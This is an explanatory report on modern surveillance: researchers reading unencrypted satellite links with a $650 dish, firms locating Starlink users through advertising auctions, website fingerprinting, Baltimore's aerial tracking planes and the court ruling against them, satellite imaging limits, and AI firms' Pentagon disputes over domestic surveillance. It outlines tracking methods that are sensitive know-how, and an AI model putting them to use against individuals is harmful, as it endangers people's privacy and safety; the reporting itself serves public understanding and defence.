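*Don't Look Up* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers eavesdropped on geostationary satellites from the roof of a university building in San Diego. They used equipment made for watching satellite television (a dish, motor, receiver, tuner card and cables), which cost about $650.

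A slight error in aiming the dish put the satellites at the edges of its range out of view. The team corrected the aim using the names and positions that some satellites broadcast, which brought 14 more into view. Software then searched each satellite for active transponders, the relays that customers rent to carry their traffic, and recorded three to ten minutes from each.

The recordings weren't readable at first because equipment makers package internet traffic in their own formats, many of them undocumented. Zhang and colleagues worked out the formats by studying the signals, though earlier researchers had thought the formats too varied for anyone to survey the whole industry. Their software extracted internet traffic from 238 of the 346 recordings that weren't television, compared with 52 for the best earlier public tool.

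The main scan took a week in August 2024 and covered 39 satellites and 411 transponders. Half of the links carried internet traffic that anyone could read.

Some of this traffic was private calls and texts. A phone encrypts a call on its way to the nearest tower, but a tower in a remote area may pass the call on by satellite. T-Mobile's satellite link had a security layer, but it was set to a "null cipher", which encrypts nothing. In nine hours the researchers saw the phone numbers of 2,711 T-Mobile users, and the traffic included the contents of calls and texts. A two-minute recording of traffic from TelMex, a Mexican phone company, contained 142 conversations.

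Other links belonged to governments. The Mexican government's traffic included police records about drugs and public gatherings, and the live positions of military equipment. Ships owned by the US military encrypted some of their traffic, but the researchers could read the ships' names in the rest.

| Organisation | What the researchers could read | Had they verified a fix by October 2025? |
|---|---|---|
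| T-Mobile | Texts, calls, some browsing records | Yes |
| Walmart in Mexico | Staff logins, internal emails, stock records | Yes |
| KPU, an Alaskan phone company | Data used to set up calls | Yes |
| AT&T Mexico | Phone numbers, internet traffic, security keys | No |
| TelMex | Calls and callers' numbers | No |
| Mexican government and military | Equipment positions, personnel and case records | No |
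| CFE, a Mexican electricity company | Repair orders with customers' names and addresses | No |

Traffic marked "no" in the table may no longer be readable. Several organisations told Zhang and colleagues that they had fixed the problem, but the researchers list only three fixes that they checked by scanning again. No single company is responsible for encrypting satellite links, so the researchers had to find and persuade each owner separately. On 13 October 2025 they were still withholding details of some systems, including those of utilities, ships, and offshore oil and gas platforms, while they waited for the owners to act.

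Receiving a signal leaves no trace, so nobody can tell who else was listening. Zhang and colleagues note that military and intelligence agencies can capture huge amounts of satellite traffic and that companies openly sell them the equipment. The study shows that a spy could have collected these calls cheaply, but it contains no evidence that one did. The researchers sorted their findings by hand, but an agency could use software to transcribe the calls and search them for a name or subject.

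### Why the links were unencrypted

In 2022 the NSA warned that most links of this kind had no encryption, although satellite television companies had scrambled their programmes for decades to stop people watching without paying. In the San Diego recordings, two-thirds of the television transponders used the standard scrambling method for television signals, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Television companies have more reason to scramble their signals because they lose money when strangers can watch them, while a phone company may never learn that strangers can hear its customers.

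Encryption also has drawbacks. Equipment makers may charge an extra licence fee for it, and Panasonic, which provides internet access on aircraft, told the researchers that it could use up 20 to 30 per cent of a link's capacity. Solar-powered terminals may not have enough electricity for it. Some emergency services deliberately leave encryption off because they would rather risk eavesdropping than a failed call.

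Other organisations thought their traffic was encrypted when it wasn't. KPU used a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts all traffic between two points, but the VPN unexpectedly ended at the satellite modem, so the traffic went over the air unencrypted. A link with this fault works normally, so no one notices. Suppliers told the researchers that they had no tools to check their own satellite links, but the researchers found several of these mistakes just by listening to satellite signals.

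### What encryption leaves visible

Ordinary web browsing was much better protected than phone calls. Nearly all the consumer browsing and app traffic in the recordings used TLS or QUIC, standard protocols that encrypt what a device and a website exchange. But a device must look up a website's network address before contacting it, and the researchers could read many of these lookups. On one Mexican provider's links, the lookups showed customers' devices contacting TikTok and Apple's iCloud.

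If Ruth's cruise ship had a link like this, an eavesdropper could learn that someone on the connection had visited a website for cancer patients, just as her internet provider can at home. What the eavesdropper could see depends on which part of the data's route Ruth or the ship's internet provider encrypts.

| Protection | What a stranger with a dish can still see | What the satellite company can still see |
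|---|---|---|
| None | All traffic from the satellite to the customer | All traffic in both directions |
| The website uses TLS | The site's address and often its name, times, amounts of data | The same |
| The customer uses a VPN | The VPN's address, times, amounts of data | The same |
| The satellite link is encrypted | Little more than how busy the signal is | No less than before |

The timing and volume of traffic can reveal what someone is doing, even without its content. A burst of traffic at 2 a.m. can show that somebody is awake, and a steady stream in both directions is probably a video call. Machine learning can sometimes identify the website being visited, because a news page with 40 photographs produces a different sequence of large and small packets from a page of plain text. An eavesdropper visits many sites, records the sequence from each, trains a model on these recordings,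 and then uses it to classify a sequence from the target's connection.

In *Deep Fingerprinting* (2018), Sirinam and colleagues tested this on Tor, a network that hides where people's traffic is going by relaying it through several computers. Their model correctly identified which of 95 websites a visitor had loaded more than 98 per cent of the time. This was an easy version of the problem because every visit was to one of those sites and the researchers had made the visits themselves.

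*Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022) used traffic from real Tor users. Accuracy exceeded 95 per cent when the model monitored only five popular sites, but stayed below 80 per cent with 25 sites and below 60 per cent with 100. The method is therefore much better suited to checking whether a suspect uses a particular forum than to listing everything the suspect reads.

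These figures are only a rough guide to satellite links. A listener in San Diego can receive what the satellite sends to customers but not what they send back, so part of the traffic pattern is missing. Starlink's constant switching between satellites changes the timing of the traffic, but not the size of a page. On the unencrypted links that Zhang and colleagues recorded, an eavesdropper would seldom need a model, because the lookups gave many of the names in plain text.

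Zhang and colleagues did not examine Starlink, whose signals take more complicated equipment to receive. They understood that Starlink encrypts its links but had not checked this themselves.

### Finding a Starlink user through advertisements

On 12 May 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that two companies were trying to sell governments tools for locating Starlink users. PPC Land, a news site about the advertising industry, describes the investigation in detail. One company, TargetTeam, operates from Cyprus, and its founders had worked for Israeli intelligence firms. It calls its system Stargetz. The other, Rayzone, is an established Israeli company, and the country's defence ministry oversees its sales.

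Intelligence agencies used to monitor satellite phones by tapping the lines between a satellite's ground station and a country's telephone network. Starlink doesn't depend on national networks, and one of Haaretz's sources called intercepting its traffic in the traditional way "physically impossible". TargetTeam and Rayzone say they don't intercept Starlink's traffic or break into its systems. Instead, they combine many kinds of data. Neither company has explained exactly how, but both also sell tools that use advertising data.

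To see how such a system could work, suppose a tanker has switched off the transmitter that reports its position, as ships evading sanctions sometimes do.

1. A sailor's phone joins the ship's Wi-Fi, which gets its internet connection from a Starlink terminal.
2. An app on the phone asks for an advertisement. The request to bidders includes the phone's network address, which belongs to a block that Starlink uses. It may also include the phone's coordinates and advertising identifier.
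3. An analyst sees several phones with Starlink addresses moving together across the Arabian Sea. They are probably sharing one terminal on a ship.
4. The sailor goes home on leave, and the same advertising identifier appears at a house every night. The analyst can now find the sailor's name, and perhaps the ship's.

Encrypting the satellite link does not keep the information from advertisers, because the app sends it to them deliberately. A salesman quoted by Haaretz said that even when a ship can hide, its crew still needs porn and TikTok.

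The network address alone would often not identify a terminal, because Starlink commonly makes many customers share one public address. The system therefore needs the phone's coordinates to tell terminals apart. A crew who all denied their apps access to location data would be much harder to find this way. Radio equipment might still detect their terminal, because a Starlink terminal transmits as well as receives (RNT Foundation, *We can track Starlink users…*, 2026).

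### How far anyone has checked the sellers' claims

According to the sales material, Stargetz could track close to a million terminals. Haaretz saw a live demonstration in which the system appeared to track a million terminals with 5.5 million devices connected to them. The system had supposedly "deanonymized" about 200,000 of the terminals. The map refreshed about every six minutes, and TargetTeam did not claim to track anyone in real time.

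Starlink reported nine million subscribers in 2025, so a million terminals would be roughly one in nine. Five or six devices per terminal is plausible for a household or a small crew. Haaretz could not independently verify any of these figures. The term "deanonymized" is also vague. PPC Land explains it as meaning that the system had reportedly established identifying details about the devices or their users, which could be a full name or much less.

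One example from the demonstration was a Starlink account with a Mexican phone number whose terminal was operating in Pakistan and often travelled to Iran. If correct, this result is impressive and is what a counterterrorism agency would want. But a seller chooses which examples to show, and the journalists had no way to find out how many of the other 200,000 identifications were wrong. A government could test the system by buying 50 terminals, giving them to people in different countries and asking TargetTeam to find them, but no such test has been published.

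TargetTeam also has a tool called VPNz for identifying people who use VPNs, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus based company builds tech to reveal identities of Starlink users* (2026). A third company, Shoghi, also advertises Starlink identification to governments, according to RNT Foundation, which cites a Fast Company article. The article warned that the tools could also endanger US agencies, because a growing number of them use Starlink.

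Governments have some good reasons to want these products. Drug cartels, smugglers and terrorist groups use Starlink because local phone companies can't cut them off or report them. But protesters use it for the same reason, and a system that finds smugglers' terminals will also find theirs. Iranians smuggled in tens of thousands of terminals to get around government shutdowns. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty International's Security Lab, told Haaretz that satellite services are often the last way for people in places such as Sudan, Myanmar and Iran to call for help or document abuses.

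### The buyer that kept winning Starlink's advertisements

Stronger evidence that someone is tracking Starlink users appeared in October 2026. In *Invasive Ads*, TrendAI, part of the cybersecurity company Trend Micro, analysed a buyer in the advertising auctions and accused it of tracking and profiling people in conflict zones and countries under sanctions. TrendAI identified the buyer only by a code name, SHADOW-EARTH-79. Six people familiar with the research told Reuters that the buyer was Discover-Tech, an Israeli company (Satter, 2026, *Exclusive-Alleged Israeli spy company heavily targeted Starlink users, sources say*).

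In TrendAI's data, the buyer won 12.9 per cent of the advertisements shown to Starlink users, but only 2.6 per cent across internet traffic in general. In 105 countries, it won more advertisements on Starlink than any other buyer. Torpey (2026), in *Researchers Uncover Signs of Massive Surveillance Operation on Starlink Users*, lists some of its highest shares: 91.3 per cent in Argentina, 89.1 per cent in the Philippines and 82.6 per cent in Japan. It also came first in Syria, Libya, Yemen and South Sudan, where TrendAI saw almost no demand for legitimate Western advertising.

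TrendAI concluded with "moderate-to-high confidence" that the buyer was running a tracking operation. The national shares may be less reliable than the overall share. The buyer won 66,208 advertisements on Starlink connections in the sample, according to *Ad firm suspected of tracking Starlink users* (2026). If those make up its 12.9 per cent overall share, the sample contained about 513,000 advertisements, or fewer than 5,000 per country on average, and some countries presumably had far fewer. A single large campaign could dominate a small national sample, but that would not explain why one buyer came first in 105 countries.

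Other research makes an innocent explanation less likely. In *Exposing AdFection*, published the same day, Citizen Lab accused Discover-Tech of delivering spyware through advertisements. The spyware came from Candiru, an Israeli company on a US trade blacklist, and it infected phones or computers without their owners clicking on anything. Citizen Lab found at least 45 infected devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera. Network logs showed devices contacting Discover-Tech's servers when an advertisement loaded, and a Candiru server seconds later.

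Discover-Tech's spending looked odd for an advertiser. Torpey reports that between March and June 2026 it placed about 3.77 billion bids, won roughly 442 million auctions and spent about $109,000. That is about 25 cents per thousand advertisements. The records showed no conversions, such as purchases or sign-ups, from the advertisements.

Losing bidders in an ad auction also receive the details of each phone, so a company that only wanted locations would not have needed to win. The winner can put its own code in the advertisement, and advertisements with Discover-Tech's code appeared in over 75,000 apps and on over 120,000 websites. This code could have collected more information about the device or led to an infection, as happened at Al Jazeera.

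Researchers have not publicly confirmed an infection on a Starlink connection. There is good evidence that a company linked to spyware paid to reach Starlink users around the world, but the public doesn't know whom it was looking for, what it learned about them or who its customers were. Discover-Tech did not respond to Reuters. *Alleged spy firm won ad auctions for Starlink users in 105 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that TrendAI's researchers had wanted to name the company, but executives raised legal concerns. A large US technology company and an international organisation have reportedly opened inquiries into whether Discover-Tech targeted their employees.

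### Starlink's own records and AI training

SpaceX already holds accurate versions of much of the data Stargetz tries to reconstruct, because it has to know where a terminal is to serve it and has the customer's account details. A government with power over the company could demand this data. In the United States, a court might treat the address of a fixed terminal as an ordinary business record, but the movements of a terminal on a car or boat look more like the phone locations that the Supreme Court protected in *Chatrie*.

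Starlink changed its privacy policy on 16 January 2026. *Starlink allows third-party collaborators to use personal information globally for training AI* (Duong, 2026) compares the new policy with the old one for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. Starlink can now use personal information "to train our machine learning or artificial intelligence models". The purposes it lists include improving its products and marketing, and complying with lawful government requests.

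The policy also lets Starlink share data with "third-party collaborators", a term it doesn't define. Customers who don't want these collaborators to train AI on their data have to opt out. The opt-out wording Duong quotes mentions only training by collaborators, so opting out may not stop Starlink from training its own models on the same data. Starlink also deleted a statement that it was "not knowingly selling user information". Customers can no longer rely on that statement, though its deletion doesn't show that Starlink has started selling data.

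It is unclear how much browsing information this covers. Starlink can't read pages that websites encrypt, but unless a customer uses a VPN, it can see which addresses they connect to and when. "Personal information" could include these records, but the passages Duong quotes neither include nor exclude them. A model trained on customers' connections and locations could learn their routines, which would worry more people than a model trained only on billing questions.

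Duong points to xAI, another of Musk's companies, which makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. Musk ran both SpaceX and xAI when the policy changed, so xAI was an obvious candidate to receive the data. The policy doesn't define its collaborators, so customers can't tell from it whether xAI is one of them. The changes allow the company to take data that customers gave it to get an internet connection and keep using it for new purposes. They are not evidence that Starlink or anyone else has used customers' data for surveillance.

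### Which defences work

Encrypting the satellite link is the best protection against eavesdroppers with a satellite dish. It hides calls, company traffic and website lookups at once, and customers don't have to do anything. Encryption reduces capacity, which matters on a crowded aircraft, but it is hard to justify leaving other people's phone calls readable across a continent to avoid that loss. Zhang and colleagues recommend encrypting at every level, so that one mistake, like KPU's, doesn't expose everything.

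Customers can't check whether their phone company has encrypted its satellite links. T-Mobile's users did not know that their calls were travelling by satellite, let alone without encryption. An app such as Signal would have protected their calls and messages by encrypting them from one phone to the other. A VPN would have protected their browsing but not their ordinary calls and texts.

A VPN also makes it harder to pick out satellite users in advertising data, because bidders see the VPN's address instead of one that belongs to Starlink. But an app can still send bidders the phone's coordinates and advertising identifier through the VPN. The VPN company can see which sites the customer contacts, so the customer has to trust it more than the satellite company. TargetTeam's VPNz is another reason for caution, though nobody has published a test of it.

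Hiding the pattern of the traffic is harder. It usually means adding dummy data and delays so that traffic from different websites looks alike. In the 2018 test on Tor, the most effective defence reduced the model's accuracy from over 98 per cent to about 50 per cent. But dummy data uses capacity, which many satellite users have little of and some pay for by the gigabyte. For most people, someone working out which websites they visit from the pattern of their traffic is a much smaller danger than an app giving away their location.

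Someone in Iran with a smuggled terminal should therefore worry first about the phones connected to it. Denying apps access to location, deleting the advertising identifier and blocking ads would each remove something a tracker could use. But everyone who shares the terminal would have to do the same, because one visitor's weather app could reveal the terminal's location.

Advertising companies could protect all of them at once by no longer sending bidders exact coordinates and advertising identifiers, so that no buyer could collect them through auctions. Google has blocked Discover-Tech from its auctions, and IAB Europe, an industry body, has removed it from its list of approved vendors. But Discover-Tech had been approved by both since 2020 and lost that status only after researchers investigated it. Another buyer could do the same under a different name. Withholding the data would make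 it harder for advertisers to target particular people, and apps would probably earn less from each advertisement.

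## Cameras overhead: the Baltimore aircraft and commercial imaging satellites

Leaving a phone at home stops advertising companies from tracking a person, but it doesn't hide them from a camera overhead. In 2020, aircraft photographed much of Baltimore once a second for hours at a time, and analysts used the pictures to trace people from crime scenes to houses. Some commercial satellites now take sharper pictures than those aircraft did, but they cross the sky too quickly to follow anyone through a city.

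### How analysts followed a dot

Baltimore's police first tried aerial surveillance in secret in 2016 and stopped when the press revealed it. They announced their second attempt, a six-month trial, before it began in May 2020. *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a ruling on the trial by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, describes how it worked. A company called Persistent Surveillance Systems flew the planes, and a charity, Arnold Ventures, paid for the trial. Police could use the pictures to investigate murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings.

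Each picture covered about 32 square miles. The contract allowed flights only in daylight and limited the detail to about one pixel per person, although the technology required neither limit. The Policing Project (2020) at New York University, whose audit was part of the trial, reported that each pixel covered about 1.45 square feet of ground. That seems too small, because spreading the camera's 268 million pixels over 32 square miles gives 3.3 square feet each, or a square about 56 centimetres wide. People appeared as one or a few dim pixels, and analysts could hardly tell them from bushes until they moved. A car filled 15 to 20 pixels, enough to show its rough colour and sometimes a sunroof.

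An investigation usually went like this:

1. A detective gave the company the time and place of a crime.
2. An analyst found the dots near the scene and clicked on one of them in picture after picture, forwards or backwards in time.
3. The analyst laid the resulting track over a street map and noted the addresses where it stopped.
4. The analyst checked when the track had passed a street camera or a licence-plate reader, which could supply a face or a plate number.

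The fourth step produced most of the identifications. One person's track passed more than 70 street cameras. In another case, analysts worked out exactly when a suspect had walked past a shop's camera. Detectives then ran the face in the shop's footage through recognition software and arrested him. Without the track, they would have had to watch hours of footage from many cameras.

Plate readers also helped analysts find a car again after the planes had landed for the night. One report listed 11 places where a car had stopped on three different days. The company limited such tracks to four days because the Supreme Court had protected seven days of phone records in *Carpenter*. However, detectives could make several requests in one case.

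The police had told the public and the courts that tracks would start or end at crime scenes. During the trial they added "supplemental requests", which did not have to start or end at one. In one such request, analysts watched the home of a suspect's mother over two days and tracked her visitors. The auditors thought adding these requests was an important change. Such requests are harder to check afterwards than a claim that a robbery happened at a certain corner, because only the detective knows why a particular house seemed worth watching.

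The police had also promised to delete unused pictures after 45 days. But if a request produced relevant pictures from any part of a day, the company kept all of that day's pictures, so it kept most of the pictures it took. In January 2021, the company and the police deleted all but 14.2 per cent of them.

Tracking one person through one hour of pictures took at least two hours of work, so tracking them through a 12-hour day took at least 24. Tracking all of Baltimore's roughly 590,000 residents for a day would have taken at least 14 million hours. The amount of work required therefore protected most people from being tracked, even though their movements were recorded. Software that could reliably follow the dots that represent people would remove that protection without any change to the cameras or the contract.

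### Did the planes help to solve crimes?

Most crimes happened when no plane could see them. The Daily Herald gives police figures for roughly the first three months:

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Crimes of the four types | 778 |
| Happened during flight hours | 181 |
| Happened in the area the planes were covering | 96 |
| Analysts examined the pictures | 81 |
| Police made an arrest | 17 |

Police made arrests in 21 per cent of the 81 cases with aerial analysis and 16 per cent of the rest. At the lower rate, those 81 cases would have led to 13 arrests instead of 17, a difference that could easily be chance. CBS News' *Baltimore Police Department Releases Preliminary Report On Aerial Surveillance Program* shows a similar gap in later police figures, with arrests in 24 per cent of cases with air evidence and 18 per cent of those without. Of the 874 cases, 107 had air evidence. Daytime crimes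 may also be easier to solve because more people witness them.

The research organisation RAND's *Preliminary Report Suggests Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Pilot Was Associated with Small* (2021) makes a better comparison by leaving out crimes that police solved within a day, since those seldom need aerial pictures. Among the remaining cases, the solve rate was 7 percentage points higher for those with aerial evidence than for similar cases without it, a statistically significant difference. RAND estimated that the planes may have helped solve 11 additional serious crimes.

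If the trial cost the $3.7 million originally requested, each additional crime solved cost about $335,000. A full fleet might have done better, because the trial began with one plane, added a second after nearly two months and never used the planned third. But RAND had not yet studied crime across the whole city, and criminals might have waited until dark or detectives might have neglected cases without aerial evidence.

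A survey of almost 850 residents found some support for the planes, according to the University of Baltimore's *Schaefer Center Report Finds Signs of Local Support for City's Aerial Investigation* (2020). The new mayor opposed the planes, and the city cancelled the contract in February 2021.

### Why dots without faces counted as a search

Community activists had sued before the first flight. One of them, Erricka Bridgeford, regularly visits the scenes of shootings soon after they happen, so she was more likely than most people to appear in the pictures analysts studied. A trial judge refused to stop the programme, and a panel of three appeals judges upheld that decision 2–1. In June 2021 the full Fourth Circuit reversed it 8–7.

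The city argued that the pictures showed only anonymous dots and that every track ended by nightfall. Chief Judge Gregory, writing for the majority, answered that the phone records in *Carpenter* had gaps too. Most people travel mostly in the daytime and begin and end the day at home. Police could follow a dot from a crime scene to a house, then look at the next day's pictures to see who came out.

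The trial judge had also reasoned that adding one more lawful tool to street cameras and plate readers could not turn the whole investigation into a search. Gregory replied that the police in *Carpenter* had also needed other information to make sense of the phone records, and that the search took place when officers looked at the records that made their deductions possible. The majority therefore held that police need a warrant to access the aerial data. Gregory thought Baltimore's programme was in one respect worse than the surveillance in *Carpenter*, because the government itself had recorded everyone, whereas the phone records had been collected by a phone company.

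Judge Wilkinson's dissent relied on older Supreme Court cases about aircraft, which had let police look into a fenced garden from 1,000 feet and into a greenhouse from 400 feet. The Court had also allowed aerial photographs of a Dow Chemical factory that could show objects half an inch across. Wilkinson did not see how dots on public streets could be more private than the places in those cases. He also compared the planes to drink-driving checkpoints, which stop drivers without suspecting any of them and which the Court had upheld because drink-driving was so dangerous. Baltimore had 335 murders in 2020. Four of the six other dissenters joined this part of his opinion.

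The older aircraft cases are weaker support than they seem. In each, officials looked at one place that already interested them, while Baltimore recorded everyone and let police choose later whom to follow. Checkpoints also differ, because the driver knows about the stop, it ends quickly, and it leaves no record of the driver's previous six weeks. Wilkinson was more convincing about the evidence, since the trial judge had ruled after a few weeks on a record of fewer than 100 pages, and the two sides still disagreed about what the planes could do. The audit later described tracks over several days, which supported the majority's view, though Gregory said the court was not relying on it. The Supreme Court has since weakened Wilkinson's argument that the tracks were too short to matter by finding in *Chatrie* that police conducted a search when they obtained two hours of phone locations.

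The parties settled in February 2022. According to the ACLU of Maryland, the settlement bars the city from running a similar programme. The *Order for Expungement of Records* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2022) required the police to erase all the data once the prosecutions that depended on it had ended.

### What a satellite can see

A telescope blurs together any two points that are too close to each other, however many pixels its camera has, because light spreads out slightly as it passes through the opening. The smallest detail it can show is about

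1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror width.

Green light has a wavelength of about 0.00000055 metres. For a satellite 500 kilometres up with a mirror 1.1 metres wide, the formula gives 1.22 × 0.00000055 × 500,000 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.3 metres. That resolution is typical of the sharper photographs that satellite companies sell, and finer than that of Baltimore's pictures. A car would be about 15 pixels long and 6 wide, and a person seen from above would fill one or two pixels.

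| Object | Detail needed | Mirror needed at 500 km |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 30 cm | 1.1 m |
| Characters on a number plate | About 2 cm | 17 m |
| Recognisable face | About 1 cm | 34 m |

The Hubble Space Telescope's mirror is 2.4 metres wide, and even a 34-metre mirror would probably not show a face, because moving air blurs the picture and satellite images mostly show the tops of heads. A satellite at half the height would capture twice the detail, but drag from the thin air there would soon bring it down.

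A satellite at 500 kilometres circles the Earth in about 95 minutes, and the point beneath it moves at 7 kilometres a second. If it can tilt its camera 45 degrees either way, it can keep a place in view for about two and a half minutes. By its next orbit the Earth has turned, so the satellite may take days to get another good view. Companies therefore launch groups of satellites. Planet photographs nearly all land every day, but each pixel covers a patch of ground three to four metres wide, about the size of a car. Maxar, now called Vantor, has much sharper cameras and has advertised up to 15 looks a day at some places, whereas Baltimore's planes took a picture every second.

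Clouds cover about two-thirds of the Earth at any moment and block ordinary cameras, which also need daylight. Radar satellites work through cloud and at night. They send microwave pulses to the ground and record the echoes, and software combines echoes from along the satellite's path as if one enormous antenna had received them. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the American company Umbra offers radar images with 16-centimetre resolution. Radar images show shapes and metal surfaces well, but they have no natural colour and can't show the writing on a licence plate. A moving car often appears smeared or in the wrong place.

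Other satellites locate radio transmitters. Several of them, flying in formation, receive the same signal at slightly different times. If the signal reaches one satellite a microsecond before another, the transmitter is 300 metres closer to the first, and a few such differences give its location. This is a good way to find a tanker that has stopped reporting its position but still uses its navigation radar. It works badly for ordinary mobile phones in a city, which transmit weakly and share their frequencies with thousands of others.

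### What machine learning does with the pictures

An analyst who spent one minute on each square kilometre would need 283 years, working without a break, to view all the world's land once. Software therefore does much of the initial review of images.

To build a detector, people draw boxes around thousands of aircraft, ships or vehicles in old pictures, and a model learns from these to draw boxes in new pictures. It gives each box a label and a confidence score. Adding up the boxes gives a count, such as the number of lorries at a border crossing. To find changes, software lines up two pictures of the same place and marks the differences, such as a new building. It has to ignore irrelevant differences, including snow, longer shadows and bare trees.

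Software can use one satellite's results to direct another. Suppose a radio satellite detects a ship's radar where no ship has reported its position. A program can predict where the ship will be in an hour, pick a radar satellite that will pass nearby and order an image. If the image shows two ships side by side, which may mean they are transferring oil, the program can request that a photograph be taken in the morning.

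The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies images for the armed forces and spy agencies, took over the image-recognition part of Project Maven in 2023. The Pentagon had started the project in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Through a programme called Luno, the agency also buys finished analysis from companies, including reports of changes at sites it wants to monitor.

Detectors are much better suited to counting cars than to following one. If software misses one car in ten at a factory every day, analysts can still tell from the count when the factory closed its night shift. But if the software has a 90 per cent chance of finding Ruth's car in each of 20 pictures, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of finding the car in all 20 is only 12 per cent. The software must also distinguish her car from similar ones, and it cannot read the plate.

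### Why satellites do not yet follow people

Baltimore's analysts could follow a dot because the pictures were only a second apart. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour moves about 13 metres in that time, so it is usually easy to find in the next picture. If the pictures were ten minutes apart, the car could travel five miles between them and be any of thousands of cars in the second one. Taking satellite pictures every second would therefore help analysts follow cars much more than doubling the pictures' sharpness would.

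A geostationary satellite could watch one city all day, but from that height a telescope with a 1.1-metre mirror could not make out anything smaller than about 22 metres. Lower satellites would have to take turns, and with the two-and-a-half-minute view described above, it would take at least 600 of them to keep the whole Earth in sight, even if their views never overlapped. A company could launch that many, since Starlink already has thousands of internet satellites. But a camera sharp enough to show cars can watch only a small area at a time, so following people in many cities at once would take far more satellites.

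Sending the pictures to the ground would also be a burden. Each of Baltimore's planes produced about 60 megabytes a second after compression, or 216 gigabytes an hour. A satellite could avoid this by tracking the dots with its own computer and transmitting only the tracks. Very large numbers of cheap video satellites with reliable onboard tracking software would make continuous surveillance from space possible.

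Drones and balloons are a nearer prospect. From 20 kilometres up, a lens less than 5 centimetres wide can resolve details 30 centimetres across, and a solar-powered aircraft could stay over one city for weeks.

Satellite images can already help to identify people when analysts combine them with other records. A photograph of the clinic's car park at 9 a.m. might show a silver hatchback like Ruth's. That proves little by itself, but plate readers recorded her car on the road to the clinic before nine and on the way back afterwards. The photograph would help show where the car was between those two sightings.

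### Licences and the limits they set

A private American company needs a licence to operate an imaging satellite. The licensing office has 60 days to decide on a complete application, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs Briefing to ACES* (2024). The limits on what satellites may photograph are meant mainly to protect military secrets, not the privacy of people on the ground.

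For years the government would not let American companies sell more detailed images until a foreign competitor offered the same detail, according to a comment quoted by SpaceNews. In 2020 it dropped most operating restrictions, including limits on resolution, and gave up the power to add conditions after issuing a licence, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership in Commercial Satellite*. Temporary conditions remained for satellites with abilities no competitor could match. These included a cap on radar image resolution that the Defense Department had insisted on.

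In July 2023 the government removed 39 of those conditions. Breaking Defense reports that this ended all temporary limits on the type of radar Umbra uses and let companies use certain imaging methods over more than 99 per cent of the Earth's surface. Umbra's 16-centimetre images came after these changes.

SatNews' *Balancing Orbit* (2026) explains why regulators keep loosening the rules. If an American company can't sell an image, the customer will buy a similar one abroad, so the limit costs the company money without keeping the information secret. This argument is good when foreign satellites are equally capable, but weak for capabilities that only American companies have, including some that the 2023 change covered.

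None of this settles whether police need a warrant to use satellite pictures. In the Dow Chemical case of 1986, the Supreme Court suggested that police might need a warrant to use equipment not generally available to the public, such as satellites. That reason is much weaker now that anyone with enough money can buy satellite pictures. The Baltimore ruling provides a more durable reason. Gregory wrote that the cameras' location in the air was incidental, because the case was about a record of everyone's movements that police could search afterwards. The same reasoning would apply to satellites if they ever produce such a record.

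## AI companies' Pentagon contracts and domestic surveillance

The US military can buy phone locations and satellite images, but it depends on a few companies for the AI models that could analyse them together. In early 2026, two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, tried to stop the military from using their models for domestic surveillance. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and made a deal with OpenAI, although both companies said they had ruled out that use.

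### From two exceptions to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down, based mostly on undisputed facts. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave the public. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence or for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. With those two limits in place, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

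That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Hegseth threatened otherwise to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

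Amodei refused on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other Claude as essential to it. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* replied that the law let him restrict only the use of Claude in defence contracts.

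The talks had not quite ended by 4 March, when Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Anthropic received formal notice of its designation the same day.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February and agreed to stronger limits on surveillance three days later. In May the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks. Just Security lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Because the Pentagon had so many other suppliers, Anthropic's refusal alone could not keep AI out of domestic surveillance.

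### What counts as mass surveillance

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Amodei argued that some of it is legal, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. An analyst would once have needed hours to link Ruth Adler's plate image, phone location, card payment and web visit. Amodei worries that AI can do this for everyone, "automatically and at massive scale".

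They disagreed partly because they defined the term differently. Just Security explains that the government does not count buying data as surveillance, since it isn't compelling anyone to hand the data over. The government also excludes foreign-intelligence programmes, even when they collect Americans' messages. Just Security would instead call it surveillance whenever an agency collects and analyses vast quantities of Americans' information, however the agency got it. The second definition is closer to the ordinary meaning. It also covers much existing intelligence work, including some that Anthropic supports.

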